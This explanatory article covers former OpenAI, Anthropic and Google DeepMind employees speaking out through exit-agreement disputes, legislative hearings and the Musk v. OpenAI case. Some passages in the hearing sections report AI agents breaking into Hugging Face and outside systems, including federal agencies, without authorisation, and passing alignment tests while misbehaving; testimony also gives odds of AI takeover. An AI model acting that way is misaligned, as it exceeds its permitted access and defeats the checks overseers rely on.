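# Former frontier lab employees as public critics, witnesses and advocates

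## Who the former employees are and what limits their speech

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2020, a number of people have left these companies and then talked about them in public. Some testified in court or to legislatures, some signed open letters or argued for state bills, and others published forecasts or checked their old employers' safety claims against the documents. Outsiders listen partly because they have few other ways to find out what happens inside the labs. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, points out that when something goes wrong with safety at a lab, the public currently hears only what the lab chooses to disclose.

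A former frontier lab employee is anyone who has left a job at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Google's own AI research groups, whether they resigned or were fired. Outside directors do not count. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, learned a good deal about the company but was never an employee.

The word "insider" covers both current and former employees with first-hand knowledge of a lab's work. Current staff have more recent knowledge, but they could lose their salaries by speaking out. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a case in which both kinds of insider spoke about the same event. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race to superintelligence, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed the warning while still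 working there.

A former employee's first-hand knowledge also may not cover the subject they criticise. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left Google DeepMind in October 2026, had worked on routing power through the electrical grid. She objected to Google's military contracts, but a job in grid optimisation does not by itself give anyone inside knowledge of them.

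Former employees who speak out take on one or more of four roles. A critic judges the company in public, choosing when and how to do so. A witness answers other people's questions in a formal proceeding, such as a trial or a legislative hearing. A whistleblower discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger they learned about at work. Journalists use that word loosely, but the law protects only some disclosures to some recipients, so someone the press calls a whistleblower may have no legal protection. An advocate asks for a particular decision, for instance that a legislature pass a bill or that a regulator block a corporate restructuring.

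Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, shows how one person can hold several of these roles. In June 2024 he acted as an advocate by helping to organise an open letter on employees' freedom to warn the public, and as a critic by accusing OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also treated the signatories as witnesses, but cautioned that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed.

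### Who spoke out, and when

- December 2020 to February 2021, Google: Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who together led the company's Ethical AI research team.
- May 2023, Google: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and later a Nobel laureate.
- 2024, OpenAI: Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist; Jan Leike, who led the "superalignment" team with Sutskever (alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend); William Saunders, a researcher on that team; Kokotajlo; and Miles Brundage, senior adviser on readiness for AGI.
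- February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI: Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* covered both departures, which fell in the same week.
- September 2026, Anthropic: Coxon.
- October 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: Liguori, and three OpenAI safety researchers whom the company fired. The Associated Press (October 2026), in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks", named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

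Seniority has had little to do with audience size. By Lichtenberg's figures, Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's drew about a million in two days. Coxon, the least senior of the three, passed 100 million views within days.

The list leaves out mass statements by current employees. The largest is a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

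### What a departing employee may and may not say

Two kinds of contract matter most, and people often confuse them. A confidentiality agreement is a promise not to reveal the company's non-public information, such as unpublished test results or the details of a model. Nearly every technology company uses one, and it normally outlasts the job. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, and it can cover statements that are true and contain no secrets. For example, labs publish a system card with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A former employee who reads the card and remarks that the tests look weak reveals nothing confidential, but could still breach a non-disparagement agreement.

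A company can therefore drop its non-disparagement clauses and still leave its critics able to give opinions but not evidence. This is one explanation for why some of the public charges have lacked detail. Platformer found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the coverage of the June 2024 letter. It concerned Microsoft's testing of a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine, which Microsoft denied at the time. The letter blamed the lack of detail on agreements that employees had signed. That may well be right, but outsiders can't tell whether a critic is withholding serious evidence or has none.

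OpenAI also cited confidentiality when it fired three researchers in October 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

It is often unclear how far a court would enforce a non-disparagement clause. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces private-sector labour law, severely restricted such clauses in severance agreements, but IT Brew (2024) notes that the decision did not apply to supervisors. Whistleblower statutes override private contracts for certain disclosures. But few people want to be the test case, so even a clause that would fail in court can keep someone quiet.

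The other constraint on former employees' speech is money. Labs pay much of their compensation in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, which vests in stages over several years. Employees who leave normally lose any equity that hasn't vested, but vested equity already belongs to them, much like last year's salary.

Former employees who own equity can't always sell it, though. A Google employee can sell vested shares on the stock market. OpenAI was a private company in 2024, so its staff had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company arranges and sets the rules for. A former employee excluded from every tender offer may never receive any money for their shares, even if they are worth a lot on paper. Equity also affects how others hear a critic. For example, the financial cost of Coxon's warning depends partly on what Coxon stood to gain or lose at Anthropic.

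### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI combined all of these levers in an exit agreement that departing staff had to sign. Piper (2024) described the agreement for Vox in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published on 17 May 2024, the same week that Sutskever and Leike resigned. Willison (2024) quoted the central passage the same day. The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

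Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the next day in a post on X, reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. He conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

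A second Vox report, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and made that apology harder to accept. Under the separation letter, a departing employee with vested units had 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose the units. The release came with non-disparagement and secrecy terms. A contract normally requires each side to give something of value, and OpenAI gave equity that the employee had already earned in return for lifelong silence. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

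The incorporation documents of the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity also gave the company sole discretion to reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it terminated, and absolute discretion over who could take part in tender offers.

Time pressure also pushed employees to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to read them, an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another employee, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Most signed. One who declined and sought legal advice received new papers with a different threat, that he would be ineligible for future tender offers unless he signed. Altman's statement that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity could therefore be true and still not address the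 pressure on employees to sign. OpenAI had no need to carry out its threat against those who signed, and because it controlled the only market for its shares, it could make them worthless to a holder without cancelling any.

Kokotajlo was among the few who left without signing, and he expected to forfeit his equity.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. His signature does not prove that he knew about the clauses, since chief executives sometimes sign things they have not read. But OpenAI gave no direct answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got there without his knowledge. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier, so people in the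 company knew of the problem before the public did. Todor Markov, one of twelve former employees who sought to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, later addressed Altman's conduct over these agreements in a declaration. Fortune (2025) covered the filing that included it.

OpenAI retreated in less than a week. Staff questioned Altman and other executives at a meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to a message quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The company also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the ones they had signed.

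Quartz reported one exception to the release, for former employees whose non-disparagement provision "was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. This is presumably why Bloomberg wrote that the company had released a majority of its former staff rather than all of them. The announcements did not cover confidentiality agreements.

OpenAI conceded less on share sales. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that the company did not expect this to change. This offered reassurance to people who join a competitor, but OpenAI did not promise that it would never exclude someone from a sale for criticising it.

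### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Two and a half years later a similar dispute reached Google DeepMind, this time over a clause in employment contracts rather than exit agreements. Staff in Britain had signed contracts that banned them for life from criticising the company, many as a condition of being hired, according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026), which cites a *Washington Post* report of 3 November 2026. Liguori had told the BBC that she was disregarding the restriction. Colleagues then found similar wording in their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

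A Google executive told staff that the company does not apply the restriction to former employees, and a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer extend it past the end of the job. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits Liguori with helping to force a U-turn. That seems generous, since The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that existing contracts kept the old wording. OpenAI had at least written to its former staff to release them, while DeepMind's former staff were still bound by their contracts and had to rely on Google's assurance about how it would apply them. One anonymous employee said that if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people."

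### Conditions on each kind of statement

Contracts penalise former employees for true statements, but whether there is any penalty for a false statement depends on the form it takes. The table covers the United States, where most of these statements have been made.

| Kind of statement | Under oath? | Who can challenge it | Can outsiders check it? | Penalty for falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn testimony | Yes | In court, the opposing side's lawyer; in a legislature, its members | Partly, against documents and other witnesses | Prosecution for perjury |
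| Court brief | No, though a sworn declaration may accompany it | The parties to the case; the judge may refuse the brief | Partly, against the exhibits and the case record | Court sanctions, mainly on the lawyer who signs; perjury for a false declaration |
| Open letter | No | Anyone, but nobody can compel a reply | Only where it gives specifics | A defamation suit; lost reputation |
| Document analysis | No | Anyone who has the same documents, including the company | Yes, if the documents are public | A defamation suit; lost reputation |
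| Forecast | No | Anyone | Only when the date arrives, and only if the prediction was precise | Usually none in law; lost reputation |

An oath is a limited check on testimony, because perjury means stating something material that the witness does not believe to be true. It doesn't cover honest mistakes or, in nearly all cases, sincere estimates. A witness who sincerely puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten runs no legal risk if the real figure is one in a thousand. Congressional committees can swear witnesses in but often don't, although knowingly lying to a committee's investigation can be a crime even without an oath. Cross-examination happens only in legal proceedings, where a hostile lawyer can press witnesses on what they saw themselves and what they heard from colleagues. People who file an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case, are not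 cross-examined unless one side also calls them as witnesses.

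## Testimony to legislatures

Former frontier lab employees testified at two hearings that drew wide attention, one in the US Senate in September 2024 and one at New York City Council in October 2026. Politicians wanted them to describe what goes on inside the labs. The witnesses did that, but they also repeated things they had read and made predictions, often mixing the three. Working at a lab makes someone a good source on what happened in their own team, but it helps much less with forecasting.

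People who leave one lab to help run another also testify. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of research, appeared before the same Senate subcommittee in July 2023, and Jack Clark, formerly OpenAI's policy director, appeared before a House committee in June 2025. Both spoke for Anthropic, which they co-founded, so their testimony represents the company's views.

### The Senate hearing of September 2024

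The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held its hearing on "insiders' perspectives" on 17 September 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. According to *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, it was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress.

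The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses. Only two had worked at a frontier lab, William Saunders at OpenAI and Margaret Mitchell at Google. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board, and David Evan Harris, a policy adviser at the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, had worked at Meta.

Saunders made the most specific first-hand claim. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he told the senators that OpenAI had long periods when security holes would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also described his time on the superalignment team, which was supposed to work out how to control AI systems capable of manipulating their supervisors. He said the team had to figure this out "as we went along", and that its leaders and many of its researchers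 resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

Other parts of his statement probably came from public information, though they sound like inside knowledge. Saunders resigned in February 2024, according to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*, seven months before OpenAI announced its o1 model. He told senators that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, a finding OpenAI had itself published. It is less clear whether he drew on inside knowledge when he charged that the company had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in testing for dangerous capabilities. He was in a position to see this happen, but he named no model, date or decision.

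Saunders predicted that AGI could plausibly arrive in "as little as three years", that OpenAI might miss dangerous capabilities in future systems, and that the company would not be ready in time. He asked for legal protection and a clear point of contact for employees who want to report problems, for outside testing before and after a model's release, and for an independent oversight body.

Toner, who had served on OpenAI's board, said in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) that her time there had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She did not describe the events behind this lesson. Most of her statement concerned what people inside the companies believe. She reported that many of their scientists and engineers thought AGI achievable within 10 or 20 years, and that some thought it achievable within one to three. Her account of their opinions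 is second-hand, but she is a decent source because she was a director and has long-standing contacts across the industry. She offered no forecast of her own and said she did not know how long there was to prepare.

Her recommendations were more detailed than Saunders's. She wanted Congress to:

- require developers of high-stakes systems to disclose their testing, risk management and real-world incidents
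- fund research into measuring AI capabilities and risks
- build up independent auditing, perhaps with a federal authority to license the auditors
- protect whistleblowers whose concerns fall outside existing law
- hire more technical staff into government
- clarify who is liable when AI causes harm

She also argued that fear of losing to China was a weak reason to avoid regulation, because in her view Chinese developers were "far from being poised to overtake the United States".

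Mitchell's first-hand knowledge of Google was older. She had left in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out, so she had not seen Google build or release the kind of model that prompted the hearing. Harris had worked at a company where none of the other witnesses had. Mitchell and Harris broadened the hearing beyond AGI, and TechTarget's summary listed the neglect of existing AI harms alongside the fear of future ones. The four agreed at least that it was not too late to regulate. *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account from the Princeton policy centre CITP, says the witnesses stressed this point.

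### The New York City Council hearing of October 2026

Two years later, New York City Council took up the subject. Congress had still not passed a law, and the Trump administration was relying on voluntary steps by the companies. On 5 October 2026, all 51 council members met as a Committee of the Whole for the first time since 2022, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*. Speaker Julie Menin and council member Carmen De La Rosa chaired the session, and the council had ten AI bills before it.

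Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic the month before, appeared voluntarily and in person. Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena. The subpoenas do not seem to mean that either man was reluctant. Both were already public critics. Turner had also confirmed that he planned to attend, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A subpoena can also help a willing witness, because confidentiality agreements usually make an exception for legally compelled testimony.

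The table sorts the main claims that Stan and Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reported from the three.

| Witness | Saw at first hand | Learned from others or from published material | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon (OpenAI, then Anthropic until September 2026) | His last work at Anthropic was an effort to "automate" himself; staff no longer check AI-written code very carefully | Practices at labs where he never worked | Humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, which could end in extinction |
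| Kokotajlo (OpenAI until 2024) | The "move fast and break things" attitude, as it was in his time | OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face had passable alignment scores, and OpenAI took days to find out | The labs' ability to notice misaligned AI, already poor, will get much worse |
| Turner (Google DeepMind until June 2026) | His own attempt to change Google's deal with the Pentagon | The terms of the deal | A chance of "roughly one in three" that AI takes over |

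Coxon's remark about code deserves more attention than his odds. Labs advertise how much of their code AI now writes, but only insiders can see how carefully anyone reviews it, and Coxon had been an insider a month earlier. His remark was still an impression without figures, and Anthropic could rebut it by publishing some.

Kokotajlo had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, so his best example came from the company's own disclosure that its agents had reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. Anyone could have cited this incident, but Kokotajlo added an interpretation. He said that alignment research is "more like psychology than engineering" because developers train these systems without designing them in detail, and that a safety fix may therefore turn out to be "duct tape that will fall off later".

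It is hard to tell whether Coxon and Turner disagreed about the odds, because Coxon's figure was for humanity losing control if the labs carry on as they are, while Turner's was for an AI takeover. Neither figure, as reported, came with a date or a method. Such estimates also come from people still at the labs. Toner's Senate statement quoted Amodei, a sitting chief executive, putting the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25%.

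The companies were slower to agree to attend. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, and that Meta had committed earlier. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not attend despite a subpoena, and Menin said she planned to go to court.

The representatives who did appear told the council that their products were already improving people's lives and that safety was a priority. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Menin asked each of them to quantify the risk in the worst case, and that none of the four companies gave a number. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she did not know and did not think it mattered whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, since "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called her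 answer "flippant at best".

Menin's reaction seems a bit unfair. Dwyer then said that OpenAI should not train models unless it can make an extremely strong case that humans can keep them under control. That statement is more useful to have on the record than a percentage, because someone can later ask OpenAI to produce the case. The obvious follow-up question was whether OpenAI had written one for the models it was training that week.

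Company representatives were open to some of the council's proposals. A bill sponsored by Menin would give whistleblowers a share of the fines the city recovers from AI companies. Other bills would let people harmed by AI systems sue the developers in some circumstances, make companies disclose more about their tools, and require third-party validation of some systems before deployment in the city. All ten bills were still proposals on the day of the hearing, and it is unclear how far they have moved since.

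### Turner's account of the Pentagon contract

Unlike the other two, Turner told a story in his testimony, with dates, documents and named people. He had already set it out in July in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026).

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept contracts for "all lawful use", with no exceptions for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic refused. Turner feared that Google would agree, and began to organise. He first tried to recruit Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a 2018 pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition to Dean. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but he did not take up Turner's suggestion, made over lunch on 17 March, that he lead a new body to review such contracts.

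The review body was part of a 25-page proposal that Turner had written on his days off, with comments from experts in military and surveillance law. The proposal included contract language that ruled out uses such as autonomous targeting without human control but allowed others such as missile defence. The chief scientist would appoint the review body, and Google's cloud division would hold two of its seven seats. The body could delay a deal by ten days at most. Management could overrule it, but a yearly report to all AI employees would have to record this. Turner wanted the arrangement to make bad contracts harder to sign quietly, though he did not expect it to stop them.

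On 1 April Turner messaged Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, directly. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. At the hearing Turner named them as Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter. They did not answer his first message. After a reminder, one sent him to more junior staff, who liked the proposal but warned that he would not hear back for months. He wrote to the senior pair again, pointed out that the Pentagon's deadline was 8 July, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They did not reply. News of the signed deal broke on 27 April, and Turner found out through a Signal group at 11:45 p.m. He left the company on 9 June.

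Turner is a strong witness to most of this. He wrote the proposal, sent the messages and has published a generic version of the text, and Google could contradict him from its own records if he were wrong. There is also independent evidence that many colleagues shared his objection. Fortune (2026) cited a DeepMind researcher's estimate that an open letter against military use had drawn around a thousand signatures by early May. It also reported that Google had shut down internal mailing lists after the 2018 protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, making such organising harder.

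He is a weaker witness on two points that matter more. The first is why the proposal stalled. He told the council that the policy executives "never finished evaluating it" and that Google signed while they waited. He left out the caveats in his July essay, which said that he still did not know what had happened and that there might have been a legitimate complication.

Turner also testified that the contract came "with no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". But his essay described language about what the Pentagon "should not" do, which he considered non-binding, so "no binding restrictions" would have been a fairer summary. In a shorter article, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he wrote that the deal "reportedly" had fewer restrictions than OpenAI's, so he was relying on press reports for the terms, like everyone else outside the negotiations.

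Turner's account is good evidence that a chief executive asked for a review of an employee's safeguards, and that the employee had not heard the result by the time the company signed. None of this shows that Google would have acted differently had someone read all 25 pages. Turner himself thought the chances had dropped a lot once Dean declined to champion the plan.

### How some of the statements have held up

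Saunders illustrated the speed of AI progress with an international computing competition he had trained for as a teenager. He told the senators that o1 had leapt "from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal" in it. But according to OpenAI's own announcement, a version of o1 tuned for programming had ranked in the 49th percentile under contest rules, which allow 50 submissions per problem. It passed the gold threshold only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem. OpenAI reached gold under the normal limit in August 2025, about eleven months after Saunders testified.

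Saunders's three-year timeline for AGI ends in September 2027. He used OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In late 2026, Coxon told New York's council that AI could nearly do his own research job at Anthropic. That is far short of most economically valuable work, though it is more than many senators would have expected in 2024. Even if the date passes without AGI, Saunders's claim will be nearly impossible to refute because he only called three years "plausible". Some of the people Toner described were bolder, and anyone at a lab who really expected AGI within one year was wrong by September 2025.

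Saunders's claim that employees could have stolen GPT-4 is the most serious factual allegation from either hearing, and it remains unresolved. He did not allege that anyone took anything. *The New York Times* had reported in July 2024 that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. That suggests weak security, but the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI keeps its models, and Saunders was describing a risk from employees. Access logs and internal security reviews would do much to resolve the question, and the Senate Judiciary Committee has the power to subpoena them.

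Later events have supported his warning about autonomous cyberattacks more than his other warnings. In 2024 he listed such attacks among the catastrophic risks of AGI. Chen (2026) noted in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that by the time of the New York hearing, AI agents had broken into several outside systems without authorisation, including those of federal agencies. The break-ins were not catastrophes, and they happened before anyone had built AGI as OpenAI defines it. The Hugging Face case also supports his concern that systems might pass their developers' tests and still misbehave.

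Toner's view of China looks weaker. In January 2025, four months after the hearing, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that roughly matched o1, the system that had so impressed Saunders. Her claim still holds as worded, because matching a recent American model is not the same as overtaking the United States, but she was too confident in saying "far from".

### What a hearing tests and what it leaves alone

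The legislators who call a hearing choose the witnesses, and they usually have a bill in mind. Blumenthal and Hawley had already proposed their own framework for regulating AI, and both Saunders and Toner praised it in their statements. No company representative sat on that panel. Companies were present at the New York hearing, but Menin was sponsoring a bill to pay whistleblowers and had said beforehand that they "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard". A former employee who thought the labs were handling safety well therefore had little chance of being invited. The witnesses may still be right, but the panels are not a representative sample of what former staff believe.

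Time is also short, even at a long hearing. New York's lasted just over ten hours, with 106 speakers and 830 turns at the microphone, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. On average, each speaker had under six minutes and each turn lasted about 44 seconds. That is enough time for a politician to ask a good question. Jumaane Williams, the city's public advocate, asked the companies which single guardrail they would fight hardest, according to a press release from the NYC Public Advocate (2026). But pinning down an evasive answer or comparing a witness's words with a document takes longer.

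Hearings put people on the record under their own names, and written statements like those of Saunders and Toner remain available to check. Hearings also bring out accounts, like Turner's, that companies would prefer to keep internal. But they lack an opponent who has read the file and has an hour to question a single witness. A lawyer for OpenAI would have asked Saunders how many submissions it took to win the gold medal, and whether he had reported the security holes at the time. Google's lawyer would have asked Turner whether he had ever seen the contract.

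## The amicus brief and trial testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees tried to file an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, but the judge rejected it. A year later, one of the twelve, the safety researcher Rosie Campbell, testified at the trial, and OpenAI's lawyers cross-examined her.

### The dispute

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later set up a for-profit company that could take investors' money but was controlled by the nonprofit's board. Musk, a co-founder, put in $38 million in the early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In August 2024 he sued in federal court, accusing Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of betraying a charity and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. That December OpenAI announced it would turn its for-profit arm into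 a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The new corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it and fund charitable projects. Musk wanted the court to stop this. He also owned a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI countersued, alleging that he was trying to slow it down for his own benefit.

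### What the twelve former employees argued

On 11 April 2025 Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to accept an amicus brief from twelve former OpenAI employees. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) named them as Steven Adler, Rosemary (Rosie) Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. Most had worked in safety, alignment or policy, so they were the kind of staff most likely to have cared about the nonprofit to begin with. Employees in other roles, such as sales, might have remembered its importance differently.

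The twelve former employees' main argument was that the plan would "remove central control mechanisms", as quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. A nonprofit board that governs a company can overrule its managers, even at the investors' expense, but a nonprofit that only owns shares can be outvoted. The former employees could also point to Altman's statement to the US Senate in May 2023 that the nonprofit controlled OpenAI's operations, that the company capped the profits of investors and employees, and that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

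The most concrete part of the brief concerned a promise in OpenAI's charter, its 2018 statement of principles. If another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. Keeping that promise could wipe out most of the company's value, but a nonprofit board could still order it because the board's legal duty is to the mission. The twelve argued that shareholders in control of the company would instead have every incentive to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety".

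This is a good argument because it concerns a decision that would probably go differently under the new structure. But the old structure may not have ensured that OpenAI kept the promise either. OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a competitor was close enough and careful enough to deserve help. And when the nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023, nearly the whole staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Since the board could not enforce that decision, it would also have had trouble ordering the company to stop competing.

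The twelve former employees had stronger evidence about recruitment. They said OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to attract people who worried about AI safety, and that some of them had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because of it. This is first-hand evidence, since people know why they took a job. But Musk had to prove that OpenAI's leaders broke obligations attached to his donations, and what they told recruits years later isn't enough to prove that.

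According to NBC San Diego, the signatories claimed a "significant interest" in questions about a mission and structure "that they helped shape". Markov wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk". Other former staff, including Miles Brundage and Jan Leike, objected to the plan without joining the brief. Leike wrote that it was "Not what I signed up for".

### Markov's declaration and OpenAI's reply

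Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, added a three-page declaration that was much harsher than the brief. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to staff about how much he knew of the 2024 exit agreements. He concluded from this that Altman was probably lying about other things too, including his commitment to the charter. Markov had come to see the charter as "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent" while OpenAI grew as it pleased.

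The incorporation papers that Altman signed give some support to the first step of this reasoning, though he may not have read them. The second step is much weaker, because someone can lie to staff about an embarrassing contract and still mean what he says about AGI. Markov cited no meeting or message in which Altman disowned the charter. His declaration is therefore thin evidence of what Altman intended in 2018, though it is good evidence of how the affair destroyed Markov's own trust.

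Markov had interests on both sides. He told Goldman that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. The risk was real because investors had made funding conditional on OpenAI finishing the restructuring by the end of the year. Lawyers would call his statement one against interest, and such statements deserve extra credence. But Markov was also working at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and could gain from its troubles. A researcher's salary does not normally depend on a competitor's lawsuit, so the equity seems the larger interest. His job could still have influenced his views in non-financial ways.

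OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegations about Altman. It told reporters that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere, and our mission will remain the same". It added that Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", and xAI used the same structure, a public benefit corporation.

The twelve objected to the nonprofit losing control of OpenAI. OpenAI's statement that the nonprofit would remain did not address this, since they had never suggested it would vanish. The remark about Anthropic was a fair reply to anyone who thought public benefit corporations unfit to build AGI, but the twelve were making a narrower complaint. Anthropic had been a public benefit corporation from the start, so it had no controlling charity to displace, whereas OpenAI had one and had advertised it.

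### Why the judge refused the brief

Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief on 1 May 2025, in the same order that decided which of Musk's claims could go forward. She explained in one sentence that the proposed brief contained factual assertions and did not help her understand the legal issues she needed to resolve.

The judge responded this way because she was deciding whether to dismiss parts of the case, as OpenAI had asked. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts in the plaintiff's complaint are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. More facts, however accurate, don't help at this stage because the judge is not yet weighing any. Admitting the brief into the record would also have raised a question of fairness, because OpenAI could not have questioned the twelve people whose recollections it contained. Musk's lawyers could properly present the same facts by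 calling the former employees as witnesses, as they eventually did with Campbell.

The refusal was therefore not a finding that the twelve were wrong. Gonzalez Rogers was also not opposed to outside briefs in general, since she had accepted one from Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024), dated 27 December, sought permission to support Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have frozen the restructuring until trial. The judge accepted the brief with consent from Musk's side but not from OpenAI or Microsoft.

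Timing probably explains most of the difference. A judge considering an injunction has to weigh the public interest, which an advocacy group can usefully address. Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction in March 2025. The former employees filed the following month, when their best argument, that the public would lose something if the nonprofit gave up control, was no longer relevant to any motion before her. On 5 May, after her 1 May order, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and it completed a revised restructuring that October.

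### What the jury was allowed to hear

By the spring of 2026 the case was ready for trial. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), dated 25 March, the judge ruled on which evidence the jurors could hear. Her rulings show how differently a court treats statements that legislators and journalists use freely.

Musk's lawyers wanted to use a series of social media posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left. The judge did not name him, but Leike posted his resignation thread that day. She excluded the posts as hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. Although millions of people had read Leike's thread, a jury could consider his charges only if he repeated them where OpenAI's lawyers could question him.

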